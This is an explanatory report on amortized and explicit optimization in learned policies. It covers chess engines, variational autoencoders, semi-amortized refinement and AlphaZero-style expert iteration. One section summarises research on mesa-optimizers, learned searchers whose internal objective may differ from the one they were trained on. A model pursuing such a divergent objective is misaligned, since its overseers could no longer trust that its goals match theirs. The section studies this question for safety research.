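# Amortized versus explicit optimization in learned policies

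## Two ways to arrive at a good action

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over the available actions. In most current systems the rule is a neural network, a function with millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. A policy can produce a good action in two ways. In explicit optimization, it scores candidate actions by some measure of success when the situation arises and picks the best one. In amortized optimization, training does the optimizing beforehand, over a great many situations, and produces a function that goes from situation to action in one step that takes little computation. Most capable systems do some of each. The mixture affects how much computation a system needs to run and how it fails, and some AI safety researchers think it also bears on whether the system pursues a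 goal at all.

### One position, two programs

A conventional chess program, such as the leading open-source engine Stockfish, chooses a move by searching through lines of play. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and describes its two parts: a search function that looks ahead through moves and replies, and an evaluation function that assigns a number to a position. The search assumes that each side picks what is best for itself, so it takes the highest score among the continuations when White is to move and the lowest when Black is to move. It passes these scores back up the tree until every available move has one, and the program plays the move with the best score for its side. The search can skip any branch that is provably worse than one it already has, but Stockfish still examines 70 million positions a second, according to *Mastering Chess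 and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

By contrast, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) describes chess networks trained at Google DeepMind. One version takes a text description of the board and returns a probability for each of the 1,968 moves that chess notation allows, and the policy plays the most likely legal one. The network computes these probabilities in a single forward pass, a fixed sequence of arithmetic through its layers, so an obvious recapture takes as much computation as a deep sacrifice. No program around the network tries a move and looks at the reply. The network learned its moves from Stockfish, which spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in some 530 million positions drawn from 10 million human games.

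The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from the consequences of their actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2015), the field's standard textbook, defines the reward signal as a number that the environment sends at each step and whose total the learner tries to maximize. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing before the end of the game. A value function gives the total reward expected from a state onwards, so a position can have a high value long before any reward arrives. Stockfish uses its evaluation function in place of a value function. Planning, as the textbook uses the term, means choosing a course of action by considering possible futures. This requires a model of how the world responds, and in chess the rules provide that model.

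Under Sutton and Barto's definition, a policy may be a simple function or a lookup table, or it may involve extensive computation such as a search. Calling something a policy therefore doesn't specify how it chooses actions.

### The definitions in symbols

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the general form. Let x be the context, meaning the particular problem at hand, let y be a candidate answer, and let f(y; x) be the objective, a number that is smaller for better answers. The best answer is

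y⋆(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x).

In chess x is the position, y a move, and f the value of that move with its sign flipped. Explicit optimization solves this problem afresh for each x. Amortized optimization starts from a distribution p(x) of problems that are likely to come up, takes a function ŷ_θ with parameters θ, and adjusts the parameters until the function's answers are good on average:

θ⋆ = argmin over θ of E_{x∼p(x)} [ f(ŷ_θ(x); x) ].

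Amortized optimization minimizes over the parameters of ŷ once, during training, instead of searching over answers for each input. After that, the system only evaluates ŷ at each new x. Training can also fit ŷ to solutions that a solver has already found, as Ruoss and colleagues did with Stockfish's moves.

The predicted answer may therefore be worse than y⋆(x) for a particular x, a loss known as the amortization gap. The system can also run without using the objective f. Amos calls a model fully amortized when it maps context to answer without accessing f, and notes that most amortized models are of this type. For example, when the move-predicting network plays, its program has no step that compares moves by their chance of winning.

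Real systems blur this distinction. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to predict the win percentage Stockfish would give a move in a given position. To play, the policy runs the network on every legal move, typically about thirty, and picks the one with the highest prediction. They describe the policy as searchless, and it doesn't explore lines of play, but picking the best-scoring move is explicit optimization, one move deep, against a learned evaluator. Stockfish also combines the two approaches, since version 16 scores positions with a small neural network trained on an earlier Stockfish's value estimates. AlphaZero, introduced by Silver and colleagues, falls between these two systems. Its network outputs move probabilities and a value estimate, which guide a search of only 80 thousand positions a second in chess. It beat Stockfish over 100 games without losing one.

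### Where the word comes from

Amortizing computation means spreading it over many uses. Suppose training takes time C, a forward pass takes c, and a search takes s. Over n uses, the amortized answer takes an average of C/n + c, which is less than s once n exceeds C/(s − c). In the chess case, the labels alone took about 8,864 days of Stockfish time on an unparallelized count, or roughly 1.4 seconds per position. That much computation makes sense only if the network will choose many moves. Amortization saves a lot of time when similar problems recur constantly. In one example from Amos, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

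The term entered machine learning through Bayesian inference, the calculation of how probable various hidden causes are, given an observation. Exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) began by asking how people can recognize a word or a face in a few hundred milliseconds when models of perception describe recognition as a kind of inference that is slow on computers. They answered that people and robots face many similar inference problems, so they can move part of the work into shared precomputation.

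Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested whether people store inferences and reuse them. They told 146 people that an enemy was bribing a hierarchy of military officers and asked for the odds that particular officers had defected. One hard question contained an easier one as a sub-problem. People's answers to the easier question predicted their answers to the hard one (a correlation of 0.28), but only when the easier question came first. In a second experiment, people also answered the hard question faster after the easier one. The effect is modest and the task was artificial, but the results are what one would expect if people reuse inferences.

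Around the same time, machine learning researchers were applying the idea to variational inference, which turns Bayesian inference into optimization by searching a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the true posterior. This is why the literature often uses "inference" and "optimization" interchangeably. Older methods ran a separate search for every data point. In the amortized version, as the review *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) explains, a single function, often a neural network, predicts the result for each data point, including new ones. The term "amortized" has since spread to language models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a well-trained model's short correct answer as the product of deliberation during training, and extra computation at answering time as un-amortized deliberation. It acknowledges that this is an analogy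 and not the Bayesian technique.

### Millidge's distinction

Beren Millidge's 2022 post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written while he worked at Conjecture, brought the distinction into AI safety. He used "direct" for what this report calls explicit optimization. Millidge argued that people debating advanced AI were picturing different systems. Some pictured a planner that searches a tree of possible actions in each new situation and picks the best one according to its reward function. Others pictured a policy trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error without planning over a model. In that case, reward only updates the policy during training, and the trained policy generalizes from behavior that earned reward in the past. He thought the two kinds of system would have different safety properties, and that most of modern machine learning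 is amortized.

Millidge says the best planners are hybrids. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is built around search, but it uses a learned policy to guide which moves to try and a learned value function to avoid playing every line out to the end. Pure planning does well in board games and badly when there are very many options, the outcomes are random or the state is partly hidden. He notes that people seem to be hybrids too, acting on habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

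Millidge argues that with unlimited compute, an explicit optimizer finds the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one converges on the best possible model of the solutions in its training data. A policy trained to copy Stockfish perfectly at 50 milliseconds a move would also copy its mistakes, while an unlimited search would play perfect chess. Millidge's own example is a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100. Its training text contains only people's guesses at what such a book might say, so better training gives a better imitation of the guesses.

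One commenter objected that in reinforcement learning extra compute is mostly used to gather more experience, so the training data also grow and, in the limit, include whatever solutions exploration can reach. That seems right, and it narrows the claim. The two limits differ when the dataset is fixed, but they need not differ when the system generates its own data, as AlphaZero does by training its network on the results of its own searches.

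Readers also corrected the mathematics. Millidge had written explicit optimization as variational inference, minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between a candidate q(θ; x) and the joint distribution p(x, θ). The target, a commenter pointed out, should be the posterior p(θ | x). The slip does not move the optimum, because the logarithms of the two targets differ by log p(x), which does not depend on θ. Others spotted an argmax over a loss, where one wants an argmin. More confusingly, the amortized formula used θ both for the answers and for the trained result, when the network's parameters were φ. The commenter proposed a cleaner pair, with g(x) for the system's output:

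explicit: g(x) = argmin over y in A of L(y)

amortized: g(x) = f_φ̂(x), where φ̂ = argmin over φ of E_{(x,y)∼D} [ L(y, f_φ(x)) ]

Here A is the set of options the system has the compute to consider, and D is a dataset of situations paired with solutions. L means different things in the two formulas. In the explicit formula, it scores an option on the task (and should depend on x, as Amos's f does). In the amortized formula, it measures the mismatch between a predicted solution and a recorded one. The task's objective doesn't appear in the amortized formula because it was applied earlier, in whatever process produced D.

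A later write-up by another reader kept the distinction but treated the two kinds as ends of a spectrum, because sophisticated real systems, including people, combine both. The chess programs also combine both, but one can usually identify which component compares options and which stores the results of earlier comparisons.

### An optimizer inside the policy

Components are harder to identify inside a trained network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches over parameters, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. If the network it produces also runs a search, the paper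 calls that network a mesa-optimizer and the objective it uses its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective may differ from the objective the network was trained on.

The definition concerns internal structure, so behavior alone cannot show whether a system meets it. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it does not search, because its designer did the search.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect that training will sometimes build a searcher. Say that the base optimizer has a budget P of optimization to spend, and that the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. It can spend f(r) of the budget on building a network that does an amount r of optimization for itself at run time. The remainder goes into tuning, spread over all N kinds. Each situation then receives

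(P − f(r))/N + r.

Tuning is divided by N and run-time search is not, so a larger N favors a larger r. They call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and a penalty on run-time computation favors a smaller r. They also apply the idea to chess, where a plain network trained to score moves would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play well, if it could learn to play well at all.

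Millidge asked whether training an amortized policy can produce an explicit optimizer inside it. He doubted that this would happen easily within one forward pass, which has a fixed length and is poorly suited to the branching and repetition that tree search needs. He thought it more likely across many passes, where a language model's earlier output becomes input for its later steps. One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture an explicit optimizer requires, and that the space of networks without loops is large enough to contain surprises. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is close to the case that Hubinger and colleagues imagined. It plays good chess without a search program around it, but by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, good play is not enough to tell whether its layers compute anything like a line of play.

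## How amortization works and what it loses

One can measure what an amortized policy gives up without knowing what its layers compute. It only takes a problem with known best answers to set beside the network's answers. Let the context x be a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely, and let the objective be

f(y; x) = (y − x²)².

The best answer is y⋆(x) = x², where the loss is zero, and explicit optimization finds it for whichever x comes up. For the amortized version, suppose the model can only be a straight line, ŷ(x) = ax + b. Training picks a and b to make the average of (ax + b − x²)² as small as possible. Expanding the square gives a²/3 plus the average of (b − x²)², because the cross term takes opposite values at x and −x and averages to zero. So the best a is 0, and the best b is the average of x², which is 1/3. The mean loss that remains is the variance of x²:

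1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089.

The trained model therefore outputs 1/3 for every input. This output is nearly right when x is around 0.58 and poor when x is 1, where the loss is 4/9. At x = 2, which did not appear in training, the right answer is 4 and the loss is about 13.4.

A model with an x² term would reduce the loss to zero, so the line's loss comes entirely from its limited capacity. Large networks have far more capacity, but the solutions they must predict are also far more complicated. Amos thinks models that don't evaluate f at run time work best when the solution varies predictably with the context, the answer has at most thousands of dimensions, and the range of contexts isn't too wide.

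### Two training losses

Amos distinguishes two ways to train the predictor. Regression compares the model's answer with a solution that a solver or an expert has already found:

L_reg(θ) = E_{x∼p(x)} ‖ŷ_θ(x) − y⋆(x)‖².

The objective-based loss, L_obj(θ), is the average of f(ŷ_θ(x); x), the quantity minimized in the general definition of amortized optimization. It is computed from the model's own answer, so it needs no recorded solutions.

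In the running example, the two losses are identical because f is the squared distance to the solution. They usually differ, most sharply when a problem has several best answers. Take f(y) = (y² − 1)², so that +1 and −1 are equally good, and suppose each is the recorded answer in half of the training data. The average squared error of a prediction ŷ is then ŷ² + 1, which is smallest at ŷ = 0. But f(0) = 1, the worst value of f between the two solutions. A car trained this way on drivers who pass an obstacle on the left as often as on the right would steer into the obstacle.

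Objective-based training avoids the problem. Its gradient here is 4ŷ(ŷ² − 1), which pushes any positive prediction toward +1 and any negative one toward −1. A model that outputs a probability for each option also avoids it. For example, the chess network that predicts Stockfish's moves can split its probability between two equally good moves.

Regression also doesn't account for how much each error changes the objective. If f(y) = y₁² + 100y₂², regression penalizes an error of 0.1 equally in either coordinate, but the error raises f by 0.01 in the first and by 1 in the second.

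The objective-based loss has a different weakness because it only uses information about f near the current prediction. If we add 0.2y to the two-solution example, the solution near −1 becomes the better one, with a value of about −0.2 against 0.2, but a prediction that starts at 0.5 still slides to the solution near +1. Regression onto the recorded best answer would move the prediction to the solution near −1. Regression also suits cases where evaluating f takes a lot of computation, as in reinforcement learning, where it may mean running the environment. Copying an expert's actions by regression is common there and is called behavioral cloning.

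The gradient of the objective-based loss shows how amortization turns many separate optimizations into one:

∇_θ L_obj = E_{x∼p(x)} [ (D_θ ŷ_θ(x))ᵀ ∇_y f(ŷ_θ(x); x) ].

Gradient descent on a single problem would use the factor ∇_y f to improve y. The factor D_θ ŷ converts that improvement into a change in the shared parameters. In the running example, updates from problems with x near 1 move b toward 1, updates from problems with x near 0 move it toward 0, and b settles at 1/3, where the updates cancel. Explicit optimization would update each problem's y separately.

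### Variational inference, step by step

The term "amortization gap" comes from variational inference, where *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* measured the gap. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) credits that paper with first discussing it.

An image model might draw a short list of hidden numbers z from a fixed distribution p(z), then draw an image x from p(x | z). Given an image, inference looks for the posterior p(z | x), the distribution of hidden numbers that could have produced it. Computing the posterior exactly requires a sum over every possible z, so variational inference searches a simpler family of distributions Q for an approximation. Q is often the set of Gaussians with independent coordinates, in which case the parameters λ of a member q are its means and variances.

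The search needs an objective that one can compute without knowing the posterior. The usual one is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(q; x) = E_{z∼q} [ log p(x, z) − log q(z) ].

Substituting p(x, z) = p(z | x) p(x) and rearranging gives

log p(x) = ELBO(q; x) + KL(q ‖ p(z | x)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The left side doesn't depend on q, so any increase in the ELBO reduces the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(x). In Amos's notation, y is λ and f is the negative of the ELBO.

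For each image, an explicit optimizer starts from a random λ, takes K gradient steps that raise the ELBO, and then updates the image generator using the λ it reached. The amortized version, called a variational autoencoder, replaces the K steps with a network called the encoder:

1. Draw an image x from the training data.
2. Run the encoder once on x to get λ.
3. Adjust the generator, also called the decoder, to raise the ELBO at that λ.
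4. Pass the gradient back through λ and adjust the encoder's parameters to raise the ELBO too.

This is objective-based training, and no recorded solutions appear anywhere in it.

### Splitting the gap

The encoder's distribution q can fall short of the posterior because the family Q doesn't contain the posterior, or because the encoder didn't find the best member of Q. Let q⋆ be the best member for a given image. Adding and subtracting its ELBO separates the two causes:

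log p(x) − ELBO(q; x) = [log p(x) − ELBO(q⋆; x)] + [ELBO(q⋆; x) − ELBO(q; x)].

The left side is the inference gap. The first bracket is the approximation gap, which equals KL(q⋆ ‖ p(z | x)) and so can't be negative. The second bracket is the amortization gap, which can't be negative either, because q⋆ has the highest ELBO in the family and q is a member of it.

The running example shows both gaps if answers above 1/2 are forbidden. At x = 1, the ideal answer is 1, the best permitted answer is 1/2, and the line still predicts 1/3. The total loss of 4/9 is the sum of an approximation gap of 1/4, which training cannot remove, and an amortization gap of 7/36.

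*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) recommends a richer family Q to reduce the approximation gap and better optimization of λ for each data point to reduce the amortization gap.

### How large the gaps were

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, estimated both gaps for autoencoders they trained on three sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a simplified version of the CIFAR-10 photographs. To find q⋆, they optimized the distribution for each image separately until it stopped improving. They estimated log p(x) with two sampling methods and took the higher result. They did this for Gaussians with independent coordinates and for a more flexible family, which passes a Gaussian through learned transformations. The gaps are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms,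 so 1 nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| Training images | Gaussian: approximation gap | Gaussian: amortization gap | Flexible: approximation gap | Flexible: amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | 14.75 | 37.47 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On digits the gaps are about equal, and on harder images amortization accounts for most of the loss. On photographs, amortization accounts for 96 percent of the loss with the flexible family. The photograph figures come from only 100 images, but the difference between the two gaps there is much larger than the error of about 1 nat that Cremer and colleagues found when they checked their estimator on simulated data.

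These numbers come from small networks in 2018, so the values matter less than the reasons for them. One reason is specific to autoencoders. The generator trains alongside the encoder and can learn to produce images whose posteriors are close to Gaussian, which shrinks the approximation gap. On digits, the gap was 3.90 for a generator with no hidden layers and 1.63 for one with four. In a game like chess, by contrast, the objective is fixed and can't adapt to the network.

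Another reason is the encoder's limited capacity. Widening it from 200 to 500 units per layer cut the Gaussian amortization gap on clothing from 4.22 to 3.09. Cremer and colleagues also froze a trained generator of digits and gave it a new encoder that could only compute a linear function, like the line in the running example. Switching to a flexible family reduced the amortization gap from 43.22 to about 13, while the approximation gap fell by less than 1.5. The flexible family's extra parameters were mostly compensating for the weak encoder. They concluded that some earlier improvements credited to richer families may have come from better amortization.

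Adding encoder capacity can hurt performance on images outside the training set. The encoders overfitted more than the generators, and an enlarged encoder did worse on held-out images than a standard encoder with a flexible family, even though the two generators were about equally good. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly expressive encoder hurts generalization, and that limiting its capacity can keep both the encoder and the generator from overfitting. On that view, some amortization gap on the training data is worth tolerating. The question is then whether the system can recover the lost quality at run time.

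### Refining the prediction

A system that still has f at run time can treat the prediction as a starting point. In the running example, a gradient step of size 1/4 moves the answer from y to

y − (1/4) · 2(y − x²) = (y + x²)/2,

which is halfway to the optimum. Each step therefore divides the loss by four. Two steps bring the mean loss from 0.089 to below 0.006. At x = 2, four steps bring it from 13.4 to about 0.05, so refinement also repairs a prediction that was far outside the training range.

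A system with no learned model that starts every problem at y = 0 has a mean loss of 1/5, only 2.25 times that of the trained line. Since each step divides the loss by four, the trained line saves a little more than half a step. A good predictor helps refinement more when each step takes a lot of computation or when gradient descent tends to fail from a poorly chosen starting point.

Amos calls a model semi-amortized if it uses f while producing its answer. The simplest way to build one is to train the predictor alone and add refinement afterward. In *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018) instead trained the encoder by backpropagating through the refinement, so that it learned to produce starting points from which K gradient steps reach a good solution.

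Doubling f for positive x in the running example shows why that could matter. One step of size 1/4 now lands exactly on x² when x is positive, and still goes halfway there when x is negative. A line trained by regression without the step stays at 1/3, and its mean loss after one step is 1/90. A line trained through the step can ignore positive x, where any start works, and fit only negative x. It becomes −x − 1/6, and its mean loss after the step is 1/1440, sixteen times smaller. But its raw prediction at x = 1 is −7/6, when the right answer is 1. Kim and colleagues had the same problem. Unless they limited the size of the gradients, their model relied too heavily on refinement and the encoder's own predictions were poor.

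"Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders" first tests its method on artificial sequences from a known generator, where the best achievable negative log-likelihood is an estimated 19.63 (lower is better). With the true generator held fixed, amortized inference with a single pass of the encoder reached 21.77, 20 steps of explicit optimization from a random start reached 22.33, and the semi-amortized model, which combines the two, reached 20.13.

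"Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders" reports perplexity, a measure of text prediction where lower is better, on a collection of questions from Yahoo. An ordinary language model scored 61.6. A standard variational autoencoder scored 62.5 and almost completely ignored its hidden numbers, a common failure with text. The semi-amortized model used its hidden numbers and scored 60.4 with 20 refinement steps. Adding refinement while still training the encoder on its unrefined predictions gave 62.7, so most of the benefit came from training through the steps. Running 40 explicit steps on the finished standard autoencoder only lowered its score to 62.3, because its generator had already learned from bad inferences and better inference afterward couldn't undo that. The gains were smaller on images of handwritten characters, where the semi-amortized model's negative log-likelihood was 90.05, against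 90.43 for the standard autoencoder.

Training through refinement takes a lot of computation because each update must backpropagate through every refinement step. According to Amos, most methods of this kind use only tens of steps, whereas solving a problem from scratch can take 100,000 or more.

Refining a network's prediction with a solver can work very well even when the network isn't trained through the solver's steps. *On Amortizing Convex Conjugates for Optimal Transport* (Amos, 2022) studied the problem of finding the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution into another. The standard approach repeatedly solves a small minimization for every sample during training, and earlier work had often replaced this with a network's prediction because exact solutions seemed too slow. Amos used the prediction as the starting point for a numerical solver, which often needed less than 100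 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems. On a benchmark with known answers, in 256 dimensions, the best earlier method had an error of 2.6 percent. One network trained on the objective alone had an error above 100 percent, and adding the solver to the same setup reduced it to 0.59 percent. Across eight problem sizes, the best refined version had errors 1.5 to 4.4 times lower than earlier results.

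With the solver in place, it hardly mattered whether Amos had trained the predictor by regression or on the objective. But the starting point could still matter with a third training loss, which is lowest wherever the gradient of f is zero, including at points that aren't minima. When one type of network was trained on this loss, a solver starting from its predictions failed at every problem size.

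### Learning the update itself

In these hybrids, the refinement steps come from a standard optimizer. One can also train a network to make them. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018) uses an update of the form

λ_{t+1} = g_φ(λ_t, ∇_λ ELBO),

in which the network g_φ receives the current estimate and the gradient of the objective and outputs a better estimate. For data that arrive in sequence, *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (2020) compares this to the Kalman filter, a classical method for tracking a moving object that predicts the next position and then corrects the prediction when a measurement arrives.

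In the running example, suppose the learned update is y − c · ∂f/∂y and training only sets c. The best value is 1/2, which takes any starting point to x² in one step. The rule works just as well at x = 2, although it was trained only on x between −1 and 1. It would also work if the objective changed from (y − x²)² to (y − x³)², because it uses the new gradient, while the fixed line would need retraining. It works this well only because every problem in the family has the same curvature. Still, training has amortized a method for solving the problems, and the solutions themselves come from f at run time.

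Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning with continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints. The policy for each state is a distribution over actions, usually a Gaussian with parameters λ. Its objective is the expected value of the action according to a learned evaluator Q, minus a penalty for straying from a reference distribution:

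J = E_{a∼π} [Q(s, a)] − α KL(π ‖ p).

An ordinary policy network maps the state s directly to λ. Marino and colleagues argue that this makes it an amortized optimizer, with an amortization gap like the encoder's. When they plotted J for one state of a simulated hopping robot, the network's estimate was far from the best λ, though the difference in J was fairly small. They found that the gap only slightly affects the finished policy's performance. It does more harm during training, because a policy that keeps missing the best actions doesn't collect data about them.

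Their alternative starts from an initial λ and repeatedly updates it with a network that takes s, λ and the gradient of J. It outperformed direct policy networks on standard simulated control tasks. In one state of a simulated four-legged robot, it also found two separate regions of good actions by starting from different points, whereas a direct network would give only one estimate.

Q is an estimate with errors, so a better optimizer also finds more of the places where Q is too high, and the policy then trains on inflated values. The usual safeguard is to take the lower of two estimates of Q, which amounts to subtracting one standard deviation from their mean. With this safeguard, the iterative version still overestimated values more than the direct one did, and its policy changed more quickly. Marino and colleagues had to subtract 2.5 standard deviations to reduce the overestimation and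 stabilize training.

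## How search is distilled into a network

The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish, but Stockfish did not improve in turn. Training of this kind limits a network to roughly the strength of its teacher. That limit can rise if the search also uses the network, because improving the network then improves the search, which produces better training targets.

### Expert iteration

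Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, built this loop for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells and each tries to connect a pair of opposite edges. They called the search the expert, the network the apprentice, and the method expert iteration. Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program samples positions from them.
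2. The expert searches each sampled position and records a training target, such as the move it chose.
3. A new apprentice trains on the pairs of position and target.
4. The program puts the new apprentice inside the search, which gives a new expert.

The third step is ordinary amortization, and the fourth is the addition.

The expert was a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which judges a move by simulating many continuations and averaging their results. In the plain version, each simulation starts from the current position s and repeatedly takes the move a with the highest value of

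r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c √(log n(s) / n(s,a)).

Here n(s,a) is the number of simulations that have taken move a in position s, r(s,a) is the sum of their results, n(s) is the number that have passed through s, and c is a constant. The first term favors moves that have done well and the second favors moves that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation leaves the part of the tree already built, it finishes the game with random moves.

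Anthony and colleagues added a bonus of 100 · π̂(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1) to the search, where π̂(a|s) is the apprentice network's probability for the move and n(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried it. The bonus shrinks as simulations accumulate, so the results of lookahead can outweigh the network's probabilities. With the bonus, the search won 97 percent of games against the plain search. Running the network halved the search's speed, but using the same time to run twice as many plain simulations won only 56 percent of games.

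They later gave the network a second output, an estimate of the chance of winning, to reduce the search's reliance on random playouts. Training it without severe overfitting takes more than 100,000 independent games. The expert was too slow to play that many, so they trained the estimate on games that the apprentice played by itself. The program began training with no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules. The finished version won 59.3 percent of games against MoHex 1.0, a champion program, even when MoHex ran ten times as many simulations per move. A stronger version of MoHex existed, but they couldn't test against it. Late apprentices also comfortably beat experts from earlier in training.

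*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as a form of approximate policy iteration, a classical family of methods that alternate between estimating how good a policy is and improving it. The improvement usually looks one step ahead, while a tree search looks many steps ahead.

### AlphaZero's loop

DeepMind independently developed the same algorithm for AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero extended it from Go to chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues write p for the network's move probabilities (the prior) in a position s, and v for its value estimate, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

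Silver and colleagues give the selection rule in words. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, write it as the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(s,a)),

where N is the total number of simulations that have chosen a move in s so far, and Q(s,a) is the average value that simulations found after move a. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages v into the Q of every move on the path. AlphaZero plays no random games to the end.

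Suppose a position has two legal moves. The prior gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, c is 1, and the search's values are 0 for A and 0.5 for B. These values would change during a real search, but we hold them fixed for simplicity. The first simulation takes B, because the second term is zero when N is zero. At N = 1, the search takes A, which scores 0.8 while B scores 0.5 + 0.2/2 = 0.6. The next two simulations take B and then A, because B has the higher value and A has the higher prior.

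After 800 simulations, the search returns π, the share of simulations that took each move. The table follows the information through one round.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A position s | p and v | The network |
| Search | s, and p and v for every position in the tree | π | The network's estimates, the rules, and any finished games that simulations reach |
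| Play | π in each position | A move, and eventually the result z | The rules of the game |
| Training | s, π and z | New network parameters θ | π from the search, z from the finished game |

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is smallest when v equals the average result of games from that position. If a player wins 60 percent of them, draws 30 percent and loses 10 percent, that average is 0.5. The second term is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the network to output in one pass the probabilities that took 800 simulations to compute. The last term, weighted by its own constant c, keeps the parameters small. New games then use the updated network, and the loop repeats.

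Only the target z is a real outcome, and even z comes from games between two copies of the current player. The target π comes largely from the network's own outputs, adjusted by lookahead. Those outputs are random at the start of training, so the search can rely only on the rules and the finished games it happens to reach. Accurate values can then spread backward from the ends of games to earlier positions.

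Most of AlphaZero's training computation went into search. For chess, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, to generate 44 million training games in nine hours. They used only 64 second-generation TPUs to train the networks.

### When search improves the policy

DeepMind's researchers designed the selection rule by hand. Grill and colleagues showed that it approximately solves a known kind of optimization problem. Let q be the list of the search's values for the moves, let A be the number of legal moves, and let y be any list of move probabilities. They define

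π̄ = argmax over y of [ q · y − λ KL(p ‖ y) ], with λ = c √N / (A + N).

Like the objective that Marino and colleagues used, this is an expected value minus a penalty for straying from a reference distribution, here the network's prior. The exact solution is

π̄(a) = λ p(a) / (α − q(a)),

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At each simulation, AlphaZero's rule picks the move whose extra visit raises this objective fastest, so the visit counts climb toward π̄. If π̄ stays constant during the search, the two differ by at most (A − 1)/(A + N) for any move. For this analysis, Grill and colleagues add one visit to each move's count, which avoids division by zero.

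In the two-move example, λ is 1/3 after four simulations, and π̄ gives A 0.43 and B 0.57. After 100 simulations, λ is about 0.1, and π̄ gives A 0.15 and B 0.85. The penalty shrinks as the search gets longer, so the values increasingly outweigh the prior.

According to q, π̄ can never have a lower expected value than the prior, because the formula permits y to be the prior, with a penalty of zero. But q consists of the search's own estimates, so search reliably helps only when those estimates are accurate enough. After 100 simulations, the search has moved 0.65 of the probability from A to B, for an apparent gain of 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325. If both estimates can be wrong by 0.25, the moves could really be equal and the gain zero. If B is really worth −0.5, the search has made the policy worse by 0.325, and training on the search policy teaches the network to copy the mistake.

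Real outcomes can correct this. When AlphaZero plays B and loses, z is −1 and training lowers v for the positions that followed, so later searches give B a lower value. This correction happens only if AlphaZero plays B, and a good move with a low prior could also go untested. AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the prior at the start of each search.

AlphaGo Zero also checked for improvement directly, generating games with the best network so far until a new one won 55 percent of its games against it. AlphaZero dropped the check, and Anthony and colleagues had not found one necessary in Hex. Longer searches also help, because averaging many evaluations tends to cancel their errors.

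### Copying the move or the visit counts

The simplest training target is the move the search chose. Visit counts carry more information, because they also show how close the other moves came to being chosen. Anthony and colleagues compared the two targets by training networks on 100,000 searched Hex positions. The networks predicted the search's chosen move almost equally well, with error rates of 47.0 percent when trained on chosen moves and 47.7 percent when trained on visit counts. But the network trained on visit counts was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 57 percent of games against the other.

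Their explanation is that visit counts reflect how serious a mistake is. When two moves are about equally good, the search splits its visits between them, and the loss barely penalizes a network that prefers the wrong one. When one move is much better, it gets nearly all the visits, and the loss heavily penalizes a mistake. The network can then use its limited capacity on the positions where the choice of move matters. In expert iteration, the full distribution is also useful because the next search relies on the network's probabilities for every move, including those the last search rejected.

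Visit counts are a poor target when the search is short. After four simulations in the two-move example, the search has tried each move twice, so the counts give a 50–50 split, while the exact solution is 43–57. A move that the search never tries gets a target of zero, however good it is. Grill and colleagues therefore tried training on π̄ itself, using a scaled-down MuZero on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that searches inside a learned model of its environment.

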